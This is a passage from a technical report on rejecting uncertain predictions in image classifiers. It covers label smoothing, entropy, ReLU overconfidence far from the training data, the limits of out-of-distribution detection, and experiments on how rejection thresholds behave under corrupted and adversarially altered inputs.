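Label smoothing, a common training technique, changes confidence before any temperature is applied. An ordinary training label puts a probability of 1 on the correct class and 0 on the rest. Label smoothing mixes this label with a uniform distribution over all K classes, which has weight α, so the correct class gets 1 − α + α/K and each other class gets α/K. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. With α = 0.2, the target for the correct class is 0.82, so a network that matched its targets exactly would never have a confidence above 0.82. A threshold of 0.9 would then reject every input, clean or corrupted.

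Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* that label smoothing makes a network's confidence less reliable for ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. If the network fitted the smoothed labels equally well everywhere, the ranking would not change and a lower threshold would undo the effect of smoothing. They trained two kinds of image network on ImageNet from scratch and varied only the amount of smoothing. Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate at high coverage, but once the system rejected more inputs, selective risk was higher than without smoothing, and stronger smoothing raised it further. To reach a selective risk of 1%, every network trained with smoothing had to reject nearly all images.

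The explanation lies in how training adjusts the logits. Each step pushes a logit down in proportion to the network's probability for that class minus the target. Suppose the predicted class is right with a true probability of q. The average target is q with ordinary labels and (1 − α)q + α/K with smoothed ones, so smoothing adds a downward push of

$$q - \left[(1-\alpha)q + \frac{\alpha}{K}\right] = \alpha\left(q - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

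With ten classes and α = 0.1, label smoothing's extra downward push on the top logit is 0.085 for a prediction that is right 95% of the time and 0.02 for one that is right 30% of the time. Smoothing therefore lowers the top logit most where the network is most likely to be right, which brings the top logits of right and wrong predictions closer together. In one street scene, networks trained with and without smoothing both labelled part of a sidewalk as road, but the network trained with smoothing was extremely confident in that label and the other was much less confident.

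After training, Xia and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by rescaling each image's logits according to their size, which reduces confidence more when the top logit is large. They also note that label smoothing is so common on ImageNet that researchers often don't mention it in their papers, and that many public models that are highly accurate but poor at rejecting errors were trained with it. At a fixed τ, such a model may reject more inputs than one trained on ordinary labels but remove fewer errors per rejection.

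### Confidence and entropy

With two classes, the confidence m determines the whole output, and the entropy is

$$h(m) = -m \ln m - (1-m)\ln(1-m)$$

With two classes, entropy falls as confidence rises from 0.5 to 1, so rejecting inputs with an entropy above 0.325 nats is the same as rejecting those with a confidence below 0.9.

With more classes, entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread:

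$$H = h(m) + (1-m)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

Here H_rest is the entropy of the other classes after rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. With ten classes and a top probability of 0.7, the entropy is 0.61 if the other 0.3 lies on one class (H_rest = 0) and 1.27 if it is spread evenly over the other nine (H_rest = ln 9). With a thousand classes and an even spread, the entropy would be 2.68 at the same confidence, so entropies from models with different numbers of classes are not directly comparable.

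Chow's proof that a confidence threshold is the best rule does not apply to entropy thresholds. An input with a probability of 0.7 on one of ten classes and the remainder spread evenly over the other nine has an entropy of 1.27, while an input with 0.5 on each of two classes has an entropy of 0.69. If the probabilities are accurate, the first prediction has a 30% chance of being wrong and the second has a 50% chance, so an entropy threshold of 1 would reject the safer prediction and accept the riskier one.

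A wide spread may still be a useful sign that an input belongs to an unseen class. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, trained image networks on five data sets and tested each on the other four. On average, a randomly chosen unfamiliar image had lower confidence than a randomly chosen familiar one 87.7% of the time, and higher entropy 88.4% of the time. Entropy distinguished unfamiliar images better than confidence did on four of the five data sets, by at most two percentage points, and equally well on the fifth.

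Average entropy can also rise without any change in the rejection rate. If corruption lowers every confidence from 0.999 to 0.95 in a two-class problem, average entropy rises about 25-fold, from 0.008 to 0.199, but the system still accepts every prediction at τ = 0.9.

### Splitting entropy into two parts

High entropy can come from overlap between classes (aleatoric uncertainty) or from the model's lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). In an example from Pearce and colleagues, a network trained on handwritten digits should have aleatoric uncertainty about a shape halfway between a 1 and a 7, and epistemic uncertainty about a picture of clothing.

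A single network outputs one row of probabilities and offers no way to separate the two. An ensemble, which is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, outputs several rows. If M networks give the rows p⁽¹⁾ to p⁽ᴹ⁾ and their average is p̄, then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\!\left(p^{(m)}\right)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

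Expected entropy is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions, and it is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information is what remains of the total entropy after subtracting expected entropy. It measures how much knowing which network made the prediction would tell us about the predicted label, so it is zero when all the networks agree and large when they confidently disagree. It is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which more training data should reduce.

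Bayesian models use the same formula. They have a probability distribution over possible network weights instead of one fixed set, and they average over weights drawn from it. Monte Carlo dropout, an approximation that takes little computation, runs one network several times and randomly switches off some of its units each time.

The table shows three cases for two networks and two classes.

| Probability of class A from each network | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
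|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

Suppose two networks each assign probabilities to two classes, and their outputs are averaged. The average gives each class 0.5 both when each network gives the first class 0.5 and when one gives it 0.99 and the other 0.01, so a confidence threshold treats the two cases alike. Splitting the entropy of the average into the networks' mean entropy and their disagreement distinguishes these cases. But when both networks give the same class 0.99, all three quantities are low, even if the input belongs to an unseen class and both are wrong. The split relies on the networks disagreeing about unfamiliar inputs, and networks trained on the same data may make the same mistake.

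Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, shows such failures with a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing. Even with Monte Carlo dropout, the network's predictions had very low entropy for some of the clothing and high entropy for some of the digits. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue more generally that uncertainty about an input's label is not the same as the input being unfamiliar.

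The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction is also at least as high as the networks' average entropy, because mutual information is never negative. Its confidence is never higher than their average confidence. At a fixed τ, an ensemble can therefore reject more inputs than a typical member does, including inputs that most members classify correctly. Comparing the ensemble fairly with a single network again requires a separate threshold for each.

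### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a large family of networks, confidence rises towards 100% as an input moves away from everything in the training data.

A ReLU network is built from units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, no unit's input changes sign, so the network is affine, meaning that each logit is a weighted sum of the network's input values plus a constant.

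The proof then follows a ray:

1. Take an input x and multiply all its values by a growing number r, so that rx moves away from zero in a straight line.
2. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves a region can't come back to it. There are finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually stay in one.
3. In that last region each logit is a straight line in r, of the form r·bₖ + aₖ, where the slope bₖ depends on the direction of x.
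4. The class with the steepest slope overtakes the others, and its lead grows without limit.
5. The softmax function turns a growing lead into a confidence that approaches 1.

Suppose one class has a slope of 0.5 and a constant of 0, and another has a slope of 0.2 and a constant of 1. The first class leads by 0.3r − 1, so its probability is 62% at r = 5, 88% at r = 10 and 99.3% at r = 20.

The theorem holds for almost every direction, as long as no two classes have identical weights in the last region. Hein and colleagues call it "hardly imaginable" that a normally trained network would break this condition. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing the logits by 10 makes the top logit's lead grow ten times more slowly but still without limit. A threshold doesn't help either, since confidence eventually exceeds any τ below 1.

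In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each logit is a sum of terms that shrink towards zero as the input moves away from the training examples. Far from all of them, every logit is close to zero, so each of the K classes has a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues give a formula for how far away the input must be. For example, in a ten-class network where the terms shrink as exp(−d²) at distance d and the total difference in weights between classes is at most 10, every class has a probability between 9% and 11% once the input is about 2.2 units from the nearest training example.

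### How much the theorem matters for images

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image cannot move infinitely far along a ray, and the theorem does not strictly apply. To test how often high confidence remains within the valid range, Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident, which usually took the values outside that range. They then clipped the values back into range and counted how many images still had a confidence above 95%. They repeated the test on networks that they had also trained to spread confidence evenly over the classes, both for noise images and for the most confidently classified variants they could find near each one.

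| Training data | Typical multiplier, ordinary training | Above 95% after clipping | Typical multiplier, with noise training | Above 95% after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.5 | 98.7% | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% | 49.8 | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 9.9 | 0% |

After ordinary training, almost all the clipped images still got a confidence above 95%, although none of them showed anything. Training on noise mostly prevented this and left accuracy about the same. The theorem still applied, and every network reached 99.9% confidence at some multiplier.

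These images were constructed to raise confidence. On ordinary noise, the normally trained CIFAR-10 network's average confidence did fall, from 0.95 on real test images to 0.83, but by much less than a user would want.

Pearce and colleagues explain why confidence often drops on unfamiliar images despite the theorem. They argue that drawings of two-dimensional examples, in which confidence grows towards the edges, misrepresent what happens in deep networks. In two dimensions, the obvious way to make an outlier is to scale up the values of a training example. An unfamiliar photograph is not a scaled-up version of a familiar one, and it is not clear that a digit with brighter pixels should count as unfamiliar.

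Their explanation rests on the last layer. A network turns an image into a list of features, z, and the logit for class k depends on how long z is and on the angle θₖ between it and the class's weight vector wₖ:

$$z_k = \|w_k\|\,\|z\|\cos\theta_k$$

Training tends to give the weight vectors similar lengths and to spread them evenly. It also tends to make the network filter out everything that doesn't help distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar image usually lacks the features that survive this filtering, which makes z short, or has them in combinations that make z point between the classes' weight vectors.

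Confidence falls when the feature vector gets shorter or points between classes. Suppose three classes have weight vectors of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart. A feature vector of length 4 that points straight at one class gives a confidence of 99.5%. Reducing its length to 1 lowers confidence to 69%, the same as quadrupling the softmax temperature. If the length stays at 4 but the vector points halfway between two classes, confidence is 50%.

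To test the filtering idea, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black or white pixels, then gave it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence all contained recognisable traces of digits. In another test, they fixed the last layer's weight vectors in various arrangements before training on three digits. Accuracy was about 99.5% each time, but only the evenly spread arrangement and the one learned in training separated digits from clothing well. Accuracy on familiar data is therefore weak evidence of how confidence will respond to unfamiliar data.

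The mechanism explains only part of the failure. Replacing entropy with a score for how common an image's features were in the training data raised successful comparisons from 88.4% to 92.6%. Pearce and colleagues attribute the remaining 7.4 points to feature overlap, where the network maps an unfamiliar image and a familiar one to the same features. This assumes that their estimate of how common the features were was accurate. If so, no score computed from the last layer could recover those points, because the features no longer distinguish the two images. Rounding can also make many confidences exactly equal to 1, so they can't be ranked. Networks first trained on ImageNet did much better, at 99.5% for entropy, but on different and apparently easier data sets.

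Hein and colleagues' theorem matters most for data without natural limits, such as sensor readings or laboratory values, where a wrong unit can make a number a thousand times too large. In their reply, Pearce and colleagues instead tested unrelated image collections with little overlap between classes. They warn that confidence may work less well on other kinds of unfamiliar data, and they did not test images designed to fool a network.

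The theorem does not apply to some modern designs. Layer normalization rescales the features of each input to a standard size, so the logits cannot grow without limit. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) note in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that confidence in such networks can't approach 1 far from the data. It can still settle at a high value, such as 0.99, which would pass most thresholds. Batch normalization, which uses averages from the training data, does not limit the logits in this way.

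### An extra class for unfamiliar inputs

Rashid and colleagues add a "none of the above" class and design its logit to outgrow the others. The ordinary logits are weighted sums of the features, while the extra logit is a weighted sum of the squared features, with only positive weights. Suppose an ordinary logit equals g and the extra one equals 0.01g² − 5. At g = 10, the ordinary class is ahead, 10 to −4, but from about g = 105 the extra class is ahead.

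Rashid and colleagues prove that, for any network with this extra class, the probability of an ordinary class cannot approach 1 as the input moves away along a ray, though it could still stay at 0.999. For ReLU networks, they prove the stronger result that the extra class's probability approaches 1 along almost every ray, so the system eventually rejects the input at any threshold. Neither result gives a distance at which this happens or covers unfamiliar inputs close to the training data. For those inputs, they train the extra class on 300,000 miscellaneous images.

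Their tests show that the guarantee has little to do with performance on realistic images. The table gives the share of unfamiliar inputs that networks trained on CIFAR-10 accepted when the threshold accepted 95% of familiar images. The far-away inputs were noise multiplied by 10,000.

| Method | Far-away inputs accepted | Realistic test sets, accepted on average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100% | 51.1% |
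| Density model fitted to the network's features | 0% | 38.0% |
| Extra class with an ordinary logit | 20% | 5.7% |
| Extra class with squared features | 0% | 6.0% |

The two extra-class methods did about equally well on the realistic test sets, although only the one with squared features has the guarantee, so the improvement on those sets must come mainly from the miscellaneous training images. The density model rejected every far-away input but accepted more than a third of the realistic ones.

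### Whether unseen inputs can be detected at all

A better score could avoid some of these problems, but any score has limits. A handwritten letter O can look exactly like a zero, and no rule that sees only the image can reject one and accept the other. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that this kind of overlap makes it impossible to learn a detector that works for all possible unfamiliar data.

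Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection can still fail, because the training data contain no unfamiliar examples and any finite sample is compatible with many boundaries between the two. For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues find that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a 28 by 28 image with 256 grey levels has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, so the result gives little assurance with a training set of realistic size. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection method to work everywhere.

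Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, studied a weaker goal, in which the number of examples required may depend on the data and need not be known in advance. They proved that even this goal is impossible if the only assumption is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. It becomes possible if a fixed minimum distance separates the two groups, because the system can then accept any input within that distance of a training example and reject everything else. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, the developer can work out in advance how many examples are enough.

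This rule uses distance rather than the classifier's confidence. Its success depends on a gap between familiar and unfamiliar data. The developer has to assume this gap exists, because it can't be confirmed from the training data. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detection methods may do well on common benchmarks because those benchmarks happen to have favourable properties like this.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that if different inputs can share the same score, some changes in the data leave the distribution of scores unchanged. A test that uses only the scores in a batch can't detect those changes. For example, suppose the clean data contain many pictures with a confidence of 0.98. If a new batch replaced them all with copies of one of them, the distribution of confidences would stay the same. A test that uses only these confidences and raises a false alarm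 on 5% of clean batches would also raise an alarm on 5% of the changed batches.

### What unlabelled new data can add

The developer can do better with unlabelled examples from the new source, provided the correct label for each input is the same as before. This condition covers corrupted inputs but not unseen classes. Goldwasser and colleagues introduced PQ learning for this case in 2020, where P is the training source and Q is the new one. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) states its two guarantees for a chosen small number ε. The system accepts and misclassifies at most a share ε of inputs from Q, and rejects at most a share ε of inputs from P.

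The guarantee doesn't limit how many inputs from Q the classifier rejects. If Q looks nothing like P, rejecting nearly everything may be the only safe choice. The guarantee also bounds errors as a share of all inputs, not just the accepted ones, so with ε = 1% and a rejection rate of 90% on Q, up to 10% of the accepted predictions could be wrong.

According to *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the unlabelled examples are necessary for guarantees of this kind. So a threshold fixed on clean data, before anyone has seen the new source, cannot provide these guarantees in general.

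The algorithms compare the two sources. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that repeatedly searches for a region containing a much larger share of the new inputs than of the training inputs, and rejects everything in it. Because each region contains relatively little of the training data, the rejection rate on P stays low. The algorithm is efficient when the training inputs follow certain simple distributions, such as a bell curve or random bits.

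Without such an assumption, the computation can be infeasible. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved that any efficient method for accepting or rejecting a whole test set can be turned into an efficient method for rejecting single inputs. A method that rejects a test set must have detected some difference between it and the training data, and repeated splitting can amplify that difference until it picks out individual inputs. The two tasks are therefore equally hard, even for classifiers that separate two classes with a straight boundary. An efficient solution would also solve a learning problem that has been open for decades. For straight boundaries, the difficulty disappears if the learner can request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the test set.

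Some systems keep adjusting their threshold to unlabelled incoming data, for example so that they always reject 5% of what they take to be familiar inputs. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves a limit on this by comparing two situations that produce identical data. In one, the familiar inputs have drifted and now include more odd-looking cases. In the other, a share u of the inputs is truly unfamiliar. A system that must never reject more than a share a of familiar inputs has to be careful in both, because it can't tell them apart. In the worst case, the share of unfamiliar inputs it can catch is only

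$$\frac{a}{u + a(1-u)}$$

The denominator is the share of inputs that look odd, which includes all the unfamiliar ones and a share a of the familiar ones. If all inputs are in fact familiar, the system may reject only a share a of them, so it can reject at most this fraction of the odd-looking ones. With a = 5%, the limit is 84% when 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, 34% when 10% are, and under 10% when half are. The system can catch more only if it has labels, or if the developer assumes something about how drifted inputs differ from unfamiliar ones.

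## Experiments with corrupted inputs

A threshold set on clean data is not guaranteed to work on corrupted data, so researchers have to measure how it performs there. This is fairly easy with corrupted test images because they keep their labels, so researchers still know which predictions are wrong.

### The design

The experiment has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on clean images.
2. Choose τ on separate clean images, and change neither the model nor τ after that.
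3. Apply one kind of alteration, such as noise, blur or rotation, to the test images at several strengths.
4. At each strength, record the accuracy without rejection, the rejection rate, the selective risk and the average entropy.

Each step needs separate data. *ShiftGuard*, for example, divided CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into five sets, so that no image used to fit the network was also used to set the threshold.

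The four measurements can only be interpreted together. If heavy blur lowers accuracy over all inputs from 95% to 70% but the rejection rate stays at 10%, at least 20 of every 90 accepted predictions are wrong, and users get no warning about them.

The alteration must also leave the label correct, which rotation doesn't always do. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) rotated handwritten digits by random angles of up to 360 degrees, and an ordinary network's accuracy fell to 45.9%. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a 6 turned upside down is a 9. Noise is a cleaner test. In the same work, a noisy 3 was classified as an 8 with 96.9% confidence, which a threshold of 0.95 would have accepted.

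### The founding study

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of this kind in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 16 types of corruption, each at five intensities. They compared ordinary softmax confidence with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks and several Bayesian methods. To measure calibration, they grouped predictions by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups.

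Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method tested as the corruption got stronger. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on clean images and under slight corruption, but its calibration error grew sharply at higher intensities. Good calibration on clean data is therefore a poor guide to calibration under strong corruption, and Chow's method of computing errors from rejections fails when calibration is poor.

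Ensembles degraded least, with the highest accuracy on corrupted images and the lowest calibration error at high intensities. Five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Size alone does not explain the ensembles' advantage, because when Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network, neither its accuracy nor its calibration improved under medium or strong corruption.

The methods ranked differently on handwritten digits. A Bayesian network that learns a probability distribution for each weight was the least accurate on clean images but performed best on rotated and shifted ones. The method was hard to get working on larger tasks, so results on digits are a poor guide to other data.

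The most useful results for rejection are two curves that show, for each confidence threshold, how many predictions lie above it (the coverage) and how accurate those predictions are. On images with medium Gaussian blur, the high-confidence predictions of ensembles and dropout were more accurate than those of the other methods. But the curves compare methods at the same threshold rather than the same coverage, so some of the ensembles' advantage may come from accepting fewer images.

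Ovadia and colleagues also tested a model that predicts clicks on online advertisements, using a data set of 37 million examples. They imitated change over time by replacing a growing share of the category codes with random ones. On the altered data, temperature scaling gave less accurate probabilities than no calibration. Ensembles did best at most levels of randomization, but dropout gave more accurate probabilities than ensembles when more than 60% of the codes were random.

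Finally, they tested the networks on images that belonged to none of the classes the networks were trained on. Most of the digit networks had very low entropy and high confidence on pictures of letters. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and shown house numbers, temperature scaling gave the highest entropy, even though it had become poorly calibrated on corrupted images. A higher temperature raises entropy on every image, which helps explain this result.

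In a test on text, Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on ten newsgroup topics and tested them on ten others and on sentences from an unrelated collection. They call the ten other topics "shifted"; in this report's terms, they are unseen classes. Most methods had the highest entropy on the unrelated sentences. Only the ensembles had consistently higher entropy on the new topics than on the familiar ones, so for the other methods an entropy threshold would have been a poor way to reject new topics that resemble the known ones.

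### What newer models changed

Artificial noise and blur may not represent the changes a system meets in use. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real changes, such as a new hospital scanner, a different tissue stain or wildlife cameras in new places. They warn that findings on artificial corruptions do not always carry over to changes like these.

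Their results confirm the advantage of ensembles, but starting from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, helped more. Networks that started this way were substantially better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, on both familiar and changed data. A separate test indicated that the improvement came from the earlier training, not the models' size. Ensembles of such networks were the best calibrated overall.

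Roschewitz and colleagues also improved the calibration of single networks on changed data by adding photographs of unrelated textures when they fitted the temperature. They added about a tenth as many textures as ordinary calibration images. Calibration on changed data improved for all eight tasks, even for medical scans, which look nothing like the textures. Calibration on familiar data often got worse, probably because the textures push the temperature up and lower confidence on every image. For ensembles, adding the textures often worsened calibration on changed data too.

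These gains are in calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues did not measure rejection, so a network recalibrated with textures may be no better at giving its wrong predictions lower confidence than its correct ones.

### Rejection rates at rising severity

The rejection rate usually rises with the strength of the corruption. *Beyond Confidence* (Kumar, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) applied artificial rain, fog, snow and motion blur to images at five levels. On CIFAR-100, the rejection rate rose from 27% to 58% under motion blur and from 26% to 51% under fog. Across the four conditions, average confidence fell from 89.3% to as low as 69.1%, and entropy rose from 8% to 28% of its maximum. On ImageNet, the system already rejected about half the images at the mildest level, and the rejection rate rose no higher than 63.4% under rain.

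Kumar and colleagues' system also outputs conformal prediction sets, which should contain the true label 90% of the time. Under motion blur on CIFAR-100, the share that did fell from 92.3% to 77.2%. The rejection rate more than doubled under the same blur, so it measures something different from coverage, the share of sets that contain the true label. They do not report how many of the rejected images the network would have classified correctly, so it is unclear whether the extra rejections caught errors or discarded correct predictions.

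In *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners*, Jung and Lau (2026) use disagreement among 16 networks, rather than confidence, to decide which images to reject. Eight of the networks had ordinary training, and the other eight learned from slightly altered images. They measure disagreement as the mutual information term in the entropy decomposition, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The system rejects an image when disagreement is above a threshold, which Jung and Lau fixed before testing the system on 15 standard corruptions of CIFAR-10. They repeated the whole experiment five times.

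The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures. They are approximate, because those figures are averages over the 15 corruptions.

| Severity | Accuracy without rejection | Rejection rate | Selective risk | Share of errors rejected | Share of right predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.7% | 35.1% | 1.0% | 93% | 29% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 42.6% | 1.5% | 93% | 36% |
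| 3 | 84.2% | 49.9% | 2.3% | 93% | 42% |
| 4 | 78.9% | 57.9% | 3.5% | 93% | 49% |
| 5 | 69.7% | 67.9% | 6.4% | 93% | 57% |

Disagreement was clearly useful for detecting errors. At severity 5, the selective risk was 6.4%, whereas random rejection would have left it at 30.3%. But the system rejected the same share of errors at every severity. The rejection rate rose by 33 percentage points between severity 1 and severity 5. About 20 of those points came from additional errors, and the other 13 came from correct predictions that the system would have accepted under milder corruption.

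The threshold was also strict. Jung and Lau chose it on a mixture of clean images and images altered to fool the networks, aiming for 95% accuracy among accepted predictions. At severity 1, a corrupted image had higher disagreement than a clean one only 59% of the time, so the system probably rejected many clean images as well. Much of the 35% rejection rate at severity 1 was therefore due more to the threshold than to the corruption.

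A threshold can also fail to reject more predictions when accuracy collapses. In another test, Jung and Lau used only the eight ordinary networks and set the threshold so that the system accepted about 90% of clean images. They then altered the test images with an algorithm that searches for small changes that push the networks towards a chosen wrong class. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 17.7%, but the rejection rate also fell slightly, from 10.3% to 9.2%, because the networks agreed on wrong classes. About four in five accepted predictions were errors. Adding the eight networks trained on altered images raised the rejection rate to 65.4%, but more than half of the accepted predictions were still wrong.

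Selective risk, the error rate among accepted labels, can stay nearly constant under a milder change. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* chose a rule on clean ImageNet pictures and applied it to pictures with altered brightness. As the change got stronger, the rule accepted fewer of the correct labels, but selective risk barely changed. The paper's guarantee did not cover this case, so the result depends on the network's confidence happening to track the change in brightness.

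### When a rejection is a false alarm

In Jung and Lau's experiment, the classifier would have correctly classified about 76% of the images it rejected at severity 1 and about 58% at severity 5. Sending the correctly classified images to a human reviewer would not have prevented any errors.

Those shares show when the rule is worth having. Let an error cost 1 and a rejection c, as in Chow's analysis. Of every 100 images at severity 1, the system rejects 35 and thereby avoids about 8.6 errors, so rejection saves money only if c is below 8.6/35.1, or 0.24. At severity 5 it rejects 68 and avoids about 28, and the limit is 0.42. If a review costs a third as much as an error, the same threshold loses money on mildly corrupted images and saves it on badly corrupted ones. (The comparison is with answering everything. A looser threshold might do better than either.)

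Research on deliberately altered inputs long ignored this cost. It treated the rejection of any altered input as a success, however small the alteration. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that a car which rejects a barely altered "speed limit 60" sign may need a human to step in, although it could have read the sign. They propose that the cost of a rejection should depend on the size r of the change, up to the largest change considered, ε. In the simplest version, rejecting an input costs as much as an error if the change is small, and nothing if it is larger:

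$$\text{cost of rejection} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r \le \alpha_0\,\varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here α₀ sets how much of the range counts as small. In a smoother version, the loss falls gradually, as (1 − r/ε)ᵗ. With t = 1, rejecting an input changed by a quarter of the maximum gives a loss of 0.75. For each test image, Chen and colleagues search for the change that produces the largest loss, through either an accepted error or a high-loss rejection, and then average the losses.

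CCAT, a well-known method that trains a network to lower its confidence on altered images, did well on the older measures but badly on the new one. It rejected only 1.82% of clean handwritten digits. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, its average loss was 0.245 when rejections were penalized only on unaltered images. But for 99.3% of the test digits, some change of at most 0.02 made the system reject. When those rejections also counted as errors, the loss was 0.994, close to the maximum of 1.

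Chen and colleagues' own method trains a network to withstand altered inputs, then rejects an image if a search finds a nearby image that the network classifies differently. Its loss on the same digits was 0.096 under the first scoring and 0.097 under the second. It did less well with the gradual penalty when changes were limited to 0.3, because it rejected many images with larger changes that other methods classified correctly.

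These are worst-case figures, because a search found the tiny changes that CCAT rejects. Random noise of the same size might rarely cause a rejection. The principle still applies to ordinary corruption such as blur. If a report counts every rejection of a blurred image as a success, a system that rejects anything slightly out of focus will score better.

### A second look at an altered copy

A system can also alter the image and check whether the prediction changes. If rotating the image by two degrees changes the prediction from "cat" to "dog", the first answer seems fragile. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether this check provides information that confidence alone does not. They made six slightly altered copies of each image, using rotation, brightening, noise, higher contrast, blur and JPEG compression.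 Their consistency score combines how often the predicted class stayed the same with how little the confidence changed.

On clean images, the consistency score was worse than confidence at separating right predictions from wrong ones. With four convolutional networks and four data sets, a randomly chosen right prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 87.6% of the time. It had a higher consistency score 81.9% of the time, and the consistency score took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

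A short calculation explains why the check adds so little. Call the lead of the top logit over the runner-up the margin, γ, and let Δ be the list of changes in the logits when the system alters the image. The prediction can flip only if a rival class gains at least γ on the top class. That gain is at most the sum of the sizes of the two logits' changes, and this sum is at most √2 times the length of Δ. A flip therefore requires

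$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$$

To flip a prediction with a margin of 3, the logits must move a distance of at least 2.1. The margin is already known from the original output, so flips can add information only if the logits of wrong predictions move further than those of right predictions with the same margin. To test this, Kalita and Singh sorted images into ten groups by margin. Within a group, the size of the movement distinguished wrong predictions from right ones 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

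The check did help where corruption had inflated confidence. On noisy images, the average confidence of fourteen networks trained on CIFAR-10 was 38 percentage points above their accuracy. The consistency score ranked errors 5 to 11 points better than the margin on the four types of noise, but about 4 points worse on blurred images. Blurring the image was the best single check for noise, ranking pairs correctly 87.8% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on that noise.

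To use this, however, a developer has to know what kind of corruption to expect. Kalita and Singh fitted a small model to labelled examples, using both consistency and confidence as inputs. The table shows how much this improved the ranking of errors on noisy images compared with using confidence alone.

| Labelled examples used to fit the combination | Gain on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same type of noise | 13 points |
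| Other corruptions, including other types of noise | 6.7 points |
| Clean images only | 0.9 points |
| Other corruptions, none of them noise | 0.2 points |

On blurred images, a combination fitted to other kinds of corruption was 4.6 points worse than confidence alone.

Averaging the predictions for several copies of an image worked better than checking whether the predictions agreed. For the fourteen networks, confidence averaged over mirrored and slightly shifted copies ranked errors correctly 93.9% of the time on clean images, compared with 92.0% for ordinary confidence and 90.4% for the consistency score.

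Consistency also helped against deliberate attacks, which usually raise confidence in the wrong class. Under a weak attack, clean images had higher confidence than attacked ones only 37% of the time, so a confidence threshold would have tended to reject clean images before attacked ones. The consistency score ranked the clean image higher 83% of the time. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it by also making the wrong prediction stable, but in one test this extra requirement cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 6%.

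A stable prediction can still be wrong. On retinal scans, four networks were right about 62% to 65% of the time but gave the same answer for 91% to 93% of the altered copies. Their accuracy was low partly because some diseases were rare in the training data but common in the test data. One network recognised only 12% of the scans showing drusen (deposits under the retina), and its wrong answers for these scans were as stable as its other answers.

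### Estimating accuracy from the rejection rate

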